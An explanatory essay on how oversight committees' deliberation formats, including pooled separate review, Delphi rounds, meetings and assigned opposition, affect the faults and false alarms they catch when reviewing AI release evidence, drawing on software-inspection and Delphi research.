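# How deliberation formats affect the errors that human-AI oversight committees catch

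## What an oversight committee is asked to catch, and how its errors are counted

An oversight committee is a group of people, often with AI assistance, that reviews an AI system's outputs or decides whether and how a company deploys the system. Large AI companies already have bodies that do some of this work, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council (*All the lab's AI safety plans*, 2025). OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends removing that power.

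A committee's format is its set of rules for who judges what, who sees whose opinion, in what order, and how the group arrives at a final answer. For example, members may write separate reports that a secretary merges, talk in a room until they agree, or have one member attack the proposal. Researchers have compared formats for decades, on quiz questions, forecasts, mammograms and scientific manuscripts. Hardly anyone has tested whole committees deciding on real AI releases, so the kind of error each study counted matters a good deal.

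### Finding faults and judging a release

Committees do two jobs, both often called "review". The first is finding faults in a document, an answer or a set of test results. A fault has a specific location, and one attentive person can usually find it alone. The exception is the hidden profile, a task whose right answer appears only when members combine facts that they hold separately. The second job is deciding whether to approve a release. Members weigh conflicting evidence, and no single passage settles the question.

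Collins's *Group deliberation* sets out a similar distinction from psychology. Intellective tasks have a demonstrable solution, so a member who has found it can convince the others by explaining it. Judgment tasks, such as forecasting an election, have no answer that a member can prove to the others. Fault-finding is mostly an intellective task, except that a reviewer can demonstrate that a fault exists but can rarely demonstrate that none remain.

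A file can fail to justify a release even when reviewers find no specific fault in it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, for a claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They treat the search for specific doubts separately from the question of how much confidence the whole argument deserves. For a small fragment of one case, with seven components that all had to hold, they found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component. By the same calculation, a reader who is 95% sure of each component should be only about 70% sure of the conclusion (0.95⁷), even if they found nothing wrong with any of the seven. This assumes that the components are independent and all necessary, and Barrett and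 colleagues point out that several different arguments for the same claim might do better.

### Three reviewers and an evidence file

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to release it. A security engineer, a biologist and a statistician read the evidence file first.

Such files are long. The chapter on dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not begin until page 71. The earlier pages cover jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards), whether the model respects restrictions and warnings, deception in coding work, how well overseers can monitor the model, and outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate sets of tests for two levels of biological capability, High and Critical.

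Suppose the three reviewers' file contains ten real faults. One fault is that the model's tools crashed during a cyberattack test and the testers recorded the crash as a failure by the model, which makes the model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. Another is a table whose percentages do not match its counts. The file also contains twenty passages that look wrong but are correct, such as a sudden drop in a score that occurred because the test was made harder.

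After looking for faults, a committee faces a different kind of question, which is whether to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the Astra model met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, after an earlier assessment that it might. A model meets that threshold if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. No single test shows whether a model can do all of this, so people had to judge whether the combined results showed that Astra met the threshold, and then whether the safeguards were strong enough for release.

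### The formats

Most of the debate is about four formats. In pooled separate review, each member reads the file alone and someone merges the findings by a fixed rule. Researchers call the members a nominal group because they are a group in name only. In a Delphi, members give anonymous judgments over several rounds, and between rounds a facilitator shows them the others' answers or reasons. An interacting group discusses the file freely and reaches a joint answer. In an adversarial format, someone is assigned to argue against the proposal or for its rival.

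The nominal group technique differs from a nominal group, whose members never speak to each other. Jones and Hunter's *Consensus methods for medical and health services research* (1995) describes the technique as a highly structured meeting, usually of nine to twelve experts. Participants spend several minutes writing down their views in silence. Each then contributes one idea in turn, which a facilitator records on a flip chart. The group discusses the ideas, and each member ranks them privately. After the facilitator shows the overall ranking, the members discuss it and rank again. Jones and Hunter also shorten the technique's name to "nominal group", and Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, use the phrase for the panel in a Delphi. Because the same label can refer to different formats, studies can't be reliably compared by label alone.

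In the version of Delphi that Jones and Hunter describe, the organisers gather opinions and condense them into a list of statements before the first round of rating. Participants rate their agreement with each statement, see a summary of everyone's ratings, and rate again until the answers converge enough for the organisers to stop. Jones and Hunter warn that the resulting consensus may be collective ignorance. For example, if the security engineer, the biologist and the statistician all trust the mislogged cyberattack test, another round will not help them find the fault.

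Groups that exchange opinions can do better or worse than the same people would have done apart. Process loss is the gap between what the members' abilities would allow and what the group achieves. Some of it comes from poor coordination, as when all three reviewers start at page one and run out of time before anyone reads the chapter on monitoring. Some comes from motivation, since a person who knows that two others are reading the same pages may read them less carefully. Bolger and colleagues list further hazards of discussion, including members who follow the most dominant speaker instead of the best-informed one and members who don't share facts that only they know. Process gain is an improvement that exchange makes possible. When the task is finding errors, researchers can count both directly. A meeting gain is an error that someone first finds at the meeting, and a meeting loss is an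 error that a member found beforehand but the meeting dropped.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a real error that the committee fails to report, and a false alarm is a reported error that is not real. The same terms apply to the release judgment. Approving a model that should have been held back is a miss, and blocking a sound model is a false alarm.

Much writing on group decisions ignores the difference between missed faults and false alarms. It usually starts from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes between two options. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1. Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, object that the theorem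 gives each voter a single accuracy, whereas real voters have two, one for cases where something is wrong and one for cases where nothing is. A reviewer who reports almost nothing can be very accurate on sound passages while missing most faults.

To count the errors a committee misses, researchers need to know which errors were there to find, so they plant known faults, called seeded errors, in the material. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, could report how often 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ caught major and minor errors because the researchers had planted those errors. The committee with the evidence file has no list of known errors to check against. Its errors are even harder to count when it decides whether to release a model, because if it blocks the model, no one can observe whether the model would have been harmless in use.

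### What pooling does to the numbers

Suppose the three reviewers work alone and err independently. Each has a 0.4 probability of catching any given fault and a 0.1 probability of mistaking any given sound passage for a fault. The committee's report then depends entirely on the rule for combining their lists.

If one reviewer's report is enough, the committee misses a fault only when all three reviewers miss it. The probability of that is 0.6³, or about 22%, so the committee catches about 78% of faults. It also wrongly flags 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of sound passages. If at least two reviewers must agree, the committee catches 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%, of faults and wrongly flags about 3% of sound passages. The right-hand half of the table gives the figures when the reviewers all make the same judgment on half of the faults and half of the sound passages, and judge the rest independently.

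| Rule | Faults caught, independent reviewers | False alarms, independent reviewers | Faults caught, half shared | False alarms, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Any one report counts | 78% | 27% | 59% | 19% |
| Two must agree | 35% | 3% | 38% | 6% |
| All three must agree | 6% | 0.1% | 23% | 5% |

A majority of three independent reviewers thus catches fewer faults than one reviewer working alone. On the example file, the any-report rule is expected to list about eight real faults and five false alarms, while the majority rule is expected to list three or four real faults and perhaps one false alarm. Which list is better depends on how it will be used. If a colleague can check each item in ten minutes, five false alarms add less than an hour of work, and the longer list is clearly better.

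No such check is possible in the release vote, and the any-report rule gives every member a veto. With the same error rates, three members would block 27% of sound models.

Marshall and colleagues give a general condition for setting the quorum, the share of members who must report a fault before the committee acts. For a larger group to improve on both kinds of error, the quorum must lie between the individual false-alarm rate and the individual rate of catching real cases. For these reviewers that means between 10% and 40%, so a quorum of one in three meets the condition, but two in three is too high. Under majority rule, adding reviewers makes the committee catch fewer faults. A majority of nine such reviewers catches only 27%, while a quorum of three among the nine catches 77% and raises a false alarm in 5% of sound cases. Reviewers who report only when they are sure have low rates of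 both false alarms and catches, so a committee of cautious people should act even when fewer than half its members report a fault.

Majority voting does work where individuals are better at the task. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used a computer to combine 101 radiologists' separate readings of 182 mammograms into group decisions. A single radiologist caught 76% of the cancers on average and recalled 34% of the healthy women, and so was right well over half the time in both cases. Majority voting improved both figures, and the researchers could choose which improved more by adjusting the quorum. Groups of five could catch 86% of the cancers with about as many false alarms as one radiologist, or cut the false alarms to 23% while catching about as many cancers. Sorkin, West and Robinson (1998), in *Group Performance Depends on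 the Majority Rule*, had groups of five or seven vote on whether a noisy display contained a signal, and the groups did best under a simple majority and worse under stricter rules. In both tasks, every member answered the same yes-or-no question, which is closer to voting on a release than to searching a long file.

None of these differences involved conversation. The rule for combining reports can matter as much as whether people talk, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot separate their effects. A merged list of everything anyone reported will tend to include more real faults than a list agreed on in a meeting, even if the discussion did no harm, but it will also tend to include more false alarms.

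### When reviewers miss the same things

The calculations so far assume that reviewers make errors independently, but real reviewers seldom do, because they trained in the same places and skip the same appendices. Their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to miss the same things, so adding reviewers helps less. If the three behave as one person on half of the faults, the any-report rate falls from 78% to 59%, the average of 78% and a single reviewer's 40%. The majority rule catches slightly more faults, 38% instead of 35%, but its false alarms more than double, because agreement between two people who make the same mistakes is weaker evidence of a fault.

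Statisticians express the damage from correlated errors as an effective number of independent reviewers, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between their errors. When three reviewers share half of the faults, r is 0.5 and they count as 1.5 independent reviewers. The formula describes averaged votes, so it is only approximate for the any-report rule, under which the three catch as many faults as about 1.75 independent reviewers would.

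AI reviewers can be much more alike than that example suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven model families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent models. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters. Assuming that annotators are interchangeable, Kohli estimates that human panels are worth roughly twice as many independent voters, but the correct labels came from the human majority, which may give humans an advantage. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates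 that a different set of ten AI judges is worth 3.51 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family or the style of prompt does not remove the shared errors. Labeling sentence pairs is very different from reading an evidence file, and Kohli says the correlation may differ in work such as code review.

### Where AI fits, and where the four positions part

An AI can take several roles in a committee. As a separate reviewer, it reads the file and submits its own list. As an adviser, it gives its findings to the human members, who decide what to do with them. An AI opponent argues against the release, and an AI facilitator collects and summarises the members' views and runs the rounds or the meeting. Barrett and colleagues propose a Delphi in which all the experts are language models. These roles change the calculation differently. A separate reviewer adds one more list, whereas an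 adviser whom all three members consult may raise each member's 0.4 but also make them miss the same faults.

People who want to keep reviewers apart argue that when reviewers exchange views, the loss of independence outweighs the new findings, so the committee should merge separate lists and check every item. Supporters of Delphi argue that reviewers do learn from one another's answers and reasons, provided they cannot see who is senior or who is stubborn. Defenders of open discussion object that some errors come to light only when people question each other and combine what they know, and that a conversation can resolve a false alarm in a minute. Those who favour appointed opposition worry about agreement however the committee reaches it, and want someone whose job is to argue that the model should not be released.

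Researchers disagree about whether reading another person's opinion mainly informs the reader or mainly pressures them to conform. They also disagree about whether a meeting removes more false alarms than real findings, and whether an assigned objection works as well as one the speaker believes. Some of this disagreement would disappear if each side said which task it meant, since a merged list of faults is useful for finding them but gives a committee no way of weighing those faults against the case for release. AI assistance raises all of these questions again, because a single model can advise every member of a committee at once.

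## The case for keeping reviewers apart

Most of the evidence for keeping reviewers apart comes from software inspection, in which a small team checks code or a design document for faults before other people build on it. The standard procedure goes back to a 1976 paper by Michael Fagan of IBM. Reviewers study the document alone, then meet for up to two hours. At the meeting one of them, the reader, paraphrases the document aloud, and the others interrupt when something looks wrong. Fagan expected reviewers to find the faults at the meeting because he assumed a group would notice what its members had each missed alone.

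Lawrence Votta of AT&T Bell Laboratories asked developers of a telephone switching system what made inspections effective, and 79% of them mentioned synergy, according to *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995). But the meetings took a lot of time. A release of the system could need about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more participants, and the three researchers estimated that inspections had lengthened one release from 60 weeks to 70.

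Votta then compared the faults that reviewers found before design inspection meetings at AT&T with the faults that the meetings recorded. Only about 5% of the recorded faults were new. (The 1995 review, which Votta co-wrote, gives his sample as 13 inspections and plots each one. Other papers by the same researchers give 20 or 50.) He suggested replacing the meeting with "depositions", in which the document's author meets each reviewer separately to collect their findings. By his estimate, depositions would take less effort than a meeting for teams of up to twenty reviewers and would miss only the 5% of faults that were new in the meetings.

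### Meetings that did find faults

A larger study at the same company seemed to contradict him. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, followed 88 inspections of a compiler's code over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, formerly Bell Laboratories. Across 130 meetings, 30% of the faults were meeting gains. Several other papers cite 33%, which comes from an interim report on the first 51 meetings by Porter, Toman and colleagues, also titled *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*. They suggested that design reviewers might prepare more thoroughly than code reviewers, since design faults do more damage, and that design teams were also larger.

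While the code study was still running, McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, looked for a better explanation. Many meetings produced no gains, while at some meetings 80% of the faults were new. Gains were also high when certain developers were on the team.

Interviews suggested that this happened because developers prepared differently. Some read the code to find faults, then reported them at the meeting. Others read it only to understand it and started looking for faults once the meeting began. A reviewer who prepares the second way will produce meeting gains whether or not discussion helps reviewers find faults.

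McCarthy and colleagues also used field notes from the meetings to check whether the meeting gains followed discussion. They could tell for 40% of the inspections, and in those only 30% of the gains came during or just after a visible discussion. If that share held throughout the code study, discussion accounted for roughly a tenth of all the faults (30% of the 30% that were meeting gains), and the other gains came from people looking at the code again. The researchers admit that the measure is crude, because something a reviewer learns early in a meeting may help with a fault an hour later.

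A gain rate can't show whether a meeting is worth holding. It may be high because the reviewers had barely started searching, or low because they had nearly finished. What the meeting finds should be compared with what the same people would have found by reading alone for the same number of hours.

### Meeting, or reading again

McCarthy and colleagues designed an experiment to make that comparison. Their reviewers were 21 graduate students in teams of three. Each team was to inspect two requirements specifications, which are documents that state what a program must do. One described a system for monitoring water levels in a steam plant and the other a car's cruise control. The researchers searched the documents for existing faults rather than planting any, and used the 42 they found in one and the 26 in the other as the answer key.

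Each inspection had two sessions of up to two and a half hours and followed one of three procedures. In the first, team members read the document alone to become familiar with it, without taking notes or reporting faults, then met to search it together. In the second, members searched alone and listed the faults they found, then met to combine their lists and look for more. In the third, members searched alone in both sessions, and the researchers merged all the lists.

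The third procedure makes the experiment informative. If a researcher compared teams that search and then meet with teams that only search, any fault found in the second session would count in favour of the meeting, even if a second reading would have found it too. Here, the teams that met and the teams that searched twice did the same work in the first session and had equal time in the second, so comparing their second sessions shows what a meeting adds beyond another search.

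In the first run, the teams that searched twice found 46% of the known faults. Teams that searched and then met found 23%, and teams that searched only during the meeting found 19%. The results for each document show that the gap is partly due to chance differences in who read which documents.

| Specification | Prepare, then search together | Search alone, then meet | Search alone twice |
|---|---|---|---|
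| Water-level monitor | 38% (1 team) | 29% (1 team) | 47% (4 teams) |
| Cruise control | 15% (4 teams) | 23% (2 teams) | 42% (1 team) |

Four of the five inspections without a meeting were of the water-level document, whose faults were easier to find under every procedure. Searching twice still did best on both documents, but in each comparison one side had only a single team. The merging rule also favoured searching twice, because the merged list kept everything anyone reported, while a meeting could drop items. McCarthy and colleagues put the losses from meetings at about 5%, too little to explain the difference.

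*What Makes Inspections Work?* (Porter and Votta, 1997) reports the completed experiment, which added 27 professional developers to the 21 students and had similar results. Inspections without a meeting found more faults than the two procedures with meetings, which did not differ significantly from each other. In the first session, the people who would later meet did about as well as those who would later search again. The whole advantage came from the second session, in which reviewers reading alone found more new faults than teams did by meeting. Porter and Votta also checked whether meetings were better at catching particular faults, as one would expect if some faults need discussion, and found no evidence that they were.

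Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, got a milder result from a separate experiment with 24 three-person groups. Meetings took significantly more effort than separate review but did not find significantly more faults. The two research teams had worked independently, and Porter and Johnson reanalysed both data sets in a common framework in *Assessing Software Review Meetings* (1997). They reported striking similarities, along with some differences they thought worth pursuing.

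### What meetings drop

A meeting can also reduce the number of faults a team reports. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compared two fault lists from each of 31 teams that inspected a requirements document: the pooled lists its members made separately, and the list the team produced at its meeting. The pooled lists contained significantly more faults in every class of severity, even though the meetings took extra hours.

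In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta measured meeting gains and losses separately, using the same two specifications as McCarthy and colleagues. Gains averaged 5.0% and losses 6.7% among 18 professional developers at Lucent, compared with 3.9% and 7.2% among 48 graduate students. The net change was not statistically distinguishable from zero in either group, and they concluded that on average the meetings contributed nothing to finding faults.

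Those percentages look small because they are shares of all the known faults in a document, of which the professional teams reported only about 27%. The professionals' meetings dropped nearly a quarter of the real faults that members had found beforehand, and the students' meetings dropped about a sixth. Gains made up nearly a fifth of the professional teams' final lists. Porter and Votta describe their gain rate as consistent with Votta's 5%, but his figure was a share of the faults that teams reported. On that measure, their rate would be closer to the 30% from the code inspections than to 5%. The professionals' meetings replaced a good part of the list but left its length about the same.

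Porter and Votta suggest two causes for the losses. Colleagues may talk a reviewer out of a real fault, or the reviewer may forget it or be unable to reconstruct the reasoning. In their experiment, only a day or two passed between the search and the meeting, but in practice the gap is more like one or two weeks, so forgetting may cause more losses.

In the study of 31 teams, meetings were less likely to lose a fault when more reviewers had found it beforehand, so the faults most at risk are those that only one person noticed. This is a problem for using meetings to consolidate results, because committees have several reviewers so that one can catch what the others miss. If only the security engineer notices the mislogged cyberattack test in the example file, the other two people in the meeting have read the same page and seen nothing wrong. A fault that all three had noticed would probably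 survive the discussion, but the committee would have needed only one of them to find it.

Meetings probably find so little that is new partly because only one person can speak at a time. Three people reading separately for two hours do six hours of reading, and each can linger over whatever seems odd. In an inspection meeting, all three follow the reader through the same lines at the same speed. Porter and colleagues, in their 1995 review, list other problems that earlier writers had documented. Besides making less effort, people fail to take in what a colleague has said because they are busy with their own thoughts, keep quiet about an issue that might sound stupid, or go along with the majority.

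The inspection experiments count faults, so they provide little evidence of how much each of these explanations matters. In the study of 31 teams, meetings that took more effort also gained more, which is consistent with time being the constraint, though teams with more to discuss may also have met for longer. The evidence for reduced effort is weaker. In the Maryland and Lucent experiment, reviewers who were going to meet found about as many faults in the first session as those who were not, which suggests that knowing a meeting would follow did not make them read less carefully. However, these reviewers had been told to find as many faults as possible, while the developers in the interviews who saved their searching for the meeting had no such instructions.

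### Giving reviewers different things to look for

Keeping people apart doesn't stop them from missing the same faults. The 1995 review describes an experiment in which nine three-person teams of students inspected the same requirements document, which contained 99 seeded faults. On average, a team found 35% of them. Together, the nine teams found 78%, but they would have found about 98% (1 − 0.65⁹) if they had missed faults independently. They found about as many faults as three and a half independent teams would have. No fault was found by all nine teams, but this is weak support for the original researchers' inference that the teams had not duplicated each other's work. With a 35% detection rate, almost no fault would be found by all nine teams even if they were fully independent.

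One remedy is to give each reviewer something different to look for. Porter and Votta tested this in the experiment that measured meeting losses. Some reviewers searched however they liked, and others used the same checklist as their teammates. The rest used what the researchers called scenarios, which gave each team member a different procedure. One member looked for inconsistent data types, another for functions that the document described incorrectly, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

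Among the professionals, teams using scenarios found 38% of the known faults, compared with 21% for teams using the other two methods. Among the students, the figures were 51% and 35%. The scenarios addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered, but Porter and Votta report that scenario reviewers were better at finding the faults their scenarios targeted and no worse at finding others. The checklist, the standard method in industry, was no better than having no method.

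This doesn't show that dividing the search caused the improvement. Scenario reviewers had both a different assignment from their colleagues and a step-by-step procedure for carrying it out, and either could have helped. A test in which three reviewers on one team used the same scenario would have helped separate the two effects.

*Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams in object-oriented design inspection* (2004), by contrast, found no significant difference between two methods that 54 undergraduates used to inspect software designs. Some used a common checklist, and others used perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer reads as a different user of the document would, such as a tester or a programmer. Reading "as a tester" is a looser instruction than a procedure for finding inconsistent data types, so the results may be compatible. If so, the benefit of dividing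 the work will depend on whether a committee can tell each member how to search as well as where.

In the running example, pooling raises the share of faults caught from 40% to 78% if the three reviewers err independently. If they instead split the file into three parts and each read only their own, each must catch 78% of the faults in that part to do equally well. The required share falls to 59% if the reviewers would have shared half of their judgments. That may be achievable, since each person has three times as long for each page, but nobody else can catch what the assigned reader misses. Both the security engineer and the statistician could miss a fault like the mislogged test, because the engineer might treat the failure count as the statistician's business and the statistician might take it as given. The scenario reviewers avoided this problem to some extent because they all still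 read the whole document.

Dividing the search among members also works poorly with a meeting or a majority rule. If each member looks for different things, each finding will usually come from only one member, and such findings tend to be lost in meetings. A committee that divides the work has to be willing to report a fault on one member's word, or to check it in a way that doesn't depend on how many others noticed it.

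How a committee's reviewers search may matter more than the number or size of its teams. In the Lucent code study, two reviewers did no worse than four, although one did worse than two. A later analysis of the data, which Porter and Votta summarise, attributed 50% of the variation in effectiveness to the code and the people who reviewed it, and 3% to the inspection's structure, meaning the number of reviewers, the number of teams and whether the author repaired faults between sessions. Every inspection included a meeting, so the 3% isn't evidence that meetings make no difference.

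### Searching apart and sifting together

Defenders of meetings reasonably reply that a pooled list contains many false alarms, or reports of things that aren't faults. Johnson and Tjahjono found that meetings were significantly better at reducing false alarms, and that participants preferred them. In the 2004 experiment, teams that met found fewer real faults than pooled individuals but also reported fewer false ones. Porter and Votta agree that meetings suppress false alarms and let groups make decisions and coordinate their work, but they argue that finding faults doesn't justify a meeting.

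The Lucent code inspections show how many false alarms there can be to suppress. In the interim data, almost half of the issues that reviewers raised during preparation were false alarms, compared with 24% of the issues that the meetings recorded. Porter and colleagues found a similar pattern in the final data set, where only 13% of the issues in the reviewers' preparation reports were real faults and meetings struck out about 26% of the issues each reviewer brought. Most of the rest concerned readability and coding style. Even after the meeting, 22% of the recorded issues turned out to need no change, so the author still had to do some sifting.

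Nobody knows how many real faults the meetings discarded along with the false ones. The code had no answer key, and an issue counted as suppressed when the meeting decided it was not a fault, so a real fault rejected by mistake would look like successful filtering. When Porter and Votta had an answer key, the professionals' meetings dropped nearly a quarter of the real faults that members had brought. The documents were different, so we can't assume the same figure for the code, but it suggests that some of the 26% were real faults.

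An obvious compromise is to search apart and sift together. Members search alone and submit written lists, someone merges the lists, and the committee meets only to decide which items are real. This seems to me the best reading of the inspection evidence,

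## The case for anonymous exchange in rounds

Committee members can judge a pooled list anonymously in rounds, as in the Delphi method, and so sift it without meeting in person.

### How RAND ran it

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a think tank that began in 1948 as an adviser to the US Air Force. For a study dated November 1951, RAND used questionnaires to ask seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. One expert put the number at 167 and another at more than twice that, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) later described the aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts.

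Helmer, writing as Helmer-Hirschberg, described the full procedure in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967). It takes four questionnaires. The first asks each expert for an estimate, such as the year in which some technology will come into use. The organisers send back the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half must defend or reconsider it. The organisers then edit the defences and circulate them without names, and other members may reply with counterarguments. The median of the last set of estimates becomes the group's answer.

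In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) matched each feature of the procedure to a fault of meetings. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant members, and feedback through a questionnaire cuts out off-topic talk. Taking the median of the final answers reduces the pressure to conform, because members don't have to agree.

Most experiments test a much simpler version of this exchange. In Dalkey's series at RAND in 1968, students who were not experts answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In most of the experiments, they saw only the median and quartiles of the first answers before answering again, and not each other's reasons.

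### Estimate, talk, estimate again

Other formats add a discussion between the private estimates. In a simpler form of the nominal group technique for numerical questions, members estimate alone, discuss, and estimate alone again. This form, which researchers also call "estimate-talk-estimate", omits the flip chart and the ranking.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) works in a similar way. As Hemming describes it in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, experts first study the problem independently and give a private estimate. A facilitator then shows them the group's estimates and leads a discussion, without trying to produce agreement. After the discussion, each expert gives a second, anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the protocol to rank emerging issues. The discussion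 was only meant to establish a common understanding of terms, and scores stayed anonymous in both rounds. A junior member who is unwilling to contradict the head of department in discussion can therefore still score an item differently.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) tested the protocol by having 76 people in eight groups estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, then scoring the estimates once the events had happened. The trial showed that the protocol is practical and cheap to run remotely. But all eight groups used it, so the trial can't show whether another format would have done better.

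Anonymity is harder to keep in a small committee. If the security engineer, the biologist and the statistician in the running example exchange unsigned comments, everyone will know who wrote the one about growing pathogens.

### Why the median should improve

Dalkey found that members whose first answers were far from the median were more likely to change them, and changed them by more. Distance from the true answer also made people move, but much less strongly. The people who kept their first answers, whom he called holdouts, had started out more accurate than the people who changed theirs. If the less accurate members move toward the group's average while the more accurate ones stay put, the average should move toward the truth.

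The median is harder to shift because it moves only if a member's answer crosses it. If every member adopted the median, the group would agree completely and the median would not change.

Suppose five reviewers estimate what percentage of tasks a model can complete in a cyberattack test when its tools work. The true figure is 50%.

| What happens between rounds | First answers | Second answers | Median | Mean |
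|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low members move to the median | 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 | 30, 30, 30, 50, 60 | 30 → 30 | 34 → 40 |
| Some low members move past it | 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 | 30, 40, 40, 50, 60 | 30 → 40 | 34 → 44 |
| Four members share a mistake | 10, 10, 15, 20, 50 | 15, 15, 15, 15, 20 | 15 → 15 | 21 → 16 |

When the low members only move up to the median, the mean improves but the median doesn't. The median improves when two of them notice that some colleagues gave much higher figures, recheck the log, realise that it records crashed runs as failures, and raise their estimates above the old median.

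In the last row, four members trusted the log and only the fifth allowed for the crashes. She has the right answer, but she is the furthest from the median, so she is under the most pressure to change. Once she gives way, the range of answers narrows from 40 points to 5, and the mean moves further from the truth.

Dalkey saw a milder form of this. In the first round, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of the answers, so disagreement was a useful warning. After feedback, the answers were much closer together but only slightly more accurate, and he concluded that the groups had converged too much. A committee that runs a Delphi should therefore keep the first-round answers and judge its uncertainty by their spread.

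The feedback does seem to matter, though. Dalkey had two groups answer the same questions again without seeing anyone else's answers. In one, 9 of the 20 medians improved and 9 got worse; in the other, 4 improved and 7 got worse.

### What the comparisons found

Across his main experiments, the median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and did not change on 80. Comparisons with discussion were less clear. In one, five people answering questionnaires were closer to the truth than five people in a meeting on 13 of 20 questions and further from it on the other 7, a difference that could easily be chance. In another, 23 people answered two rounds of questionnaires and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. The questionnaires improved 8 medians and worsened 4, while the discussions improved 9 and worsened 8.

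In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experimental literature, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They were more accurate than interacting groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. They were not consistently more accurate than groups using other structured formats.

Rowe and Wright warned against drawing general conclusions about Delphi from the laboratory studies because the studies differed so much from RAND's procedure, especially in the members' expertise and the feedback they received. They thought a properly run Delphi might do better. That is plausible, but it means the most studied version of Delphi is the one its supporters would least recommend. Harold Sackman, also at RAND, had been much harsher in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), where he called conventional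 Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaire methods.

In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) excluded two studies that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, which left the count at three studies to one against interacting groups. They then ran their own comparison of the four formats, with 227 students in 44 groups, 11 for each format. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. In the prediction markets, members bought and sold contracts, and the final price served as the group's estimate.

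Delphi groups were off by 5.62 percentage points on average, groups using the nominal group technique by 5.92, prediction markets by 7.07 and ordinary meetings by 7.21. The overall differences were not statistically significant. Delphi did significantly better than meetings on two questions and never significantly worse. It was also the only format to improve significantly on the average of its members' first estimates. Graefe and Armstrong point out that their setting favored meetings because the students had no bosses in the room. The students also had little information to exchange, since nobody was likely to know much that the others didn't.

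Sniezek compared Delphi with three kinds of meeting in *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), using real sales forecasts. In the "consensus" format, members talked until they agreed. In the "dialectic" format, they first listed reasons sales might be higher or lower than their average forecast. In the "dictator" format, they chose their best member and submitted that person's forecast. All four improved on simple averaging, and the largest improvements came in the first round of Delphi and from choosing the best member.

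*Improving deliberation* reproduces a textbook account of what appears to be the same experiment, with four groups of five students. Compared with the average of the separate forecasts, the dictator format reduced the error by 7.5%, Delphi by 2.3%, the dialectic by 1.3% and consensus by 0.8%. The best members' own forecasts would have reduced it by 11.6%. The groups were good at picking those members, but after the discussion the chosen members moved toward the group average and their forecasts got worse. Four groups are far too few to rank the formats, but the result does suggest a drawback of anonymity, which is that people who don't know who wrote an answer can't give more weight to the person who knows the subject. This matters little on almanac questions, where Dalkey's students could not identify a more accurate subgroup by rating their own competence, but it may matter more when a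 security engineer comments on a cyberattack test.

### From estimates to faults

These studies scored numerical estimates. When two people's estimates are wrong in opposite directions, their average can be right, and a panel can gain by being ten points off instead of fifteen. A committee looking for faults can't average its findings. If one reviewer finds the mislogged test and another finds the table with the wrong percentages, the committee needs both.

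A Delphi process for finding faults would have to work differently. Each member would submit a list of faults, and a facilitator would merge the lists, remove the names and return every item with its page number. In the next round, members would check each item and keep searching. If the rules prohibited deleting items, the final list would contain everything found by pooling separate reviews, plus anything found in the extra search. It would also include every member's verdict on each item, which would help the committee identify false alarms without a meeting.

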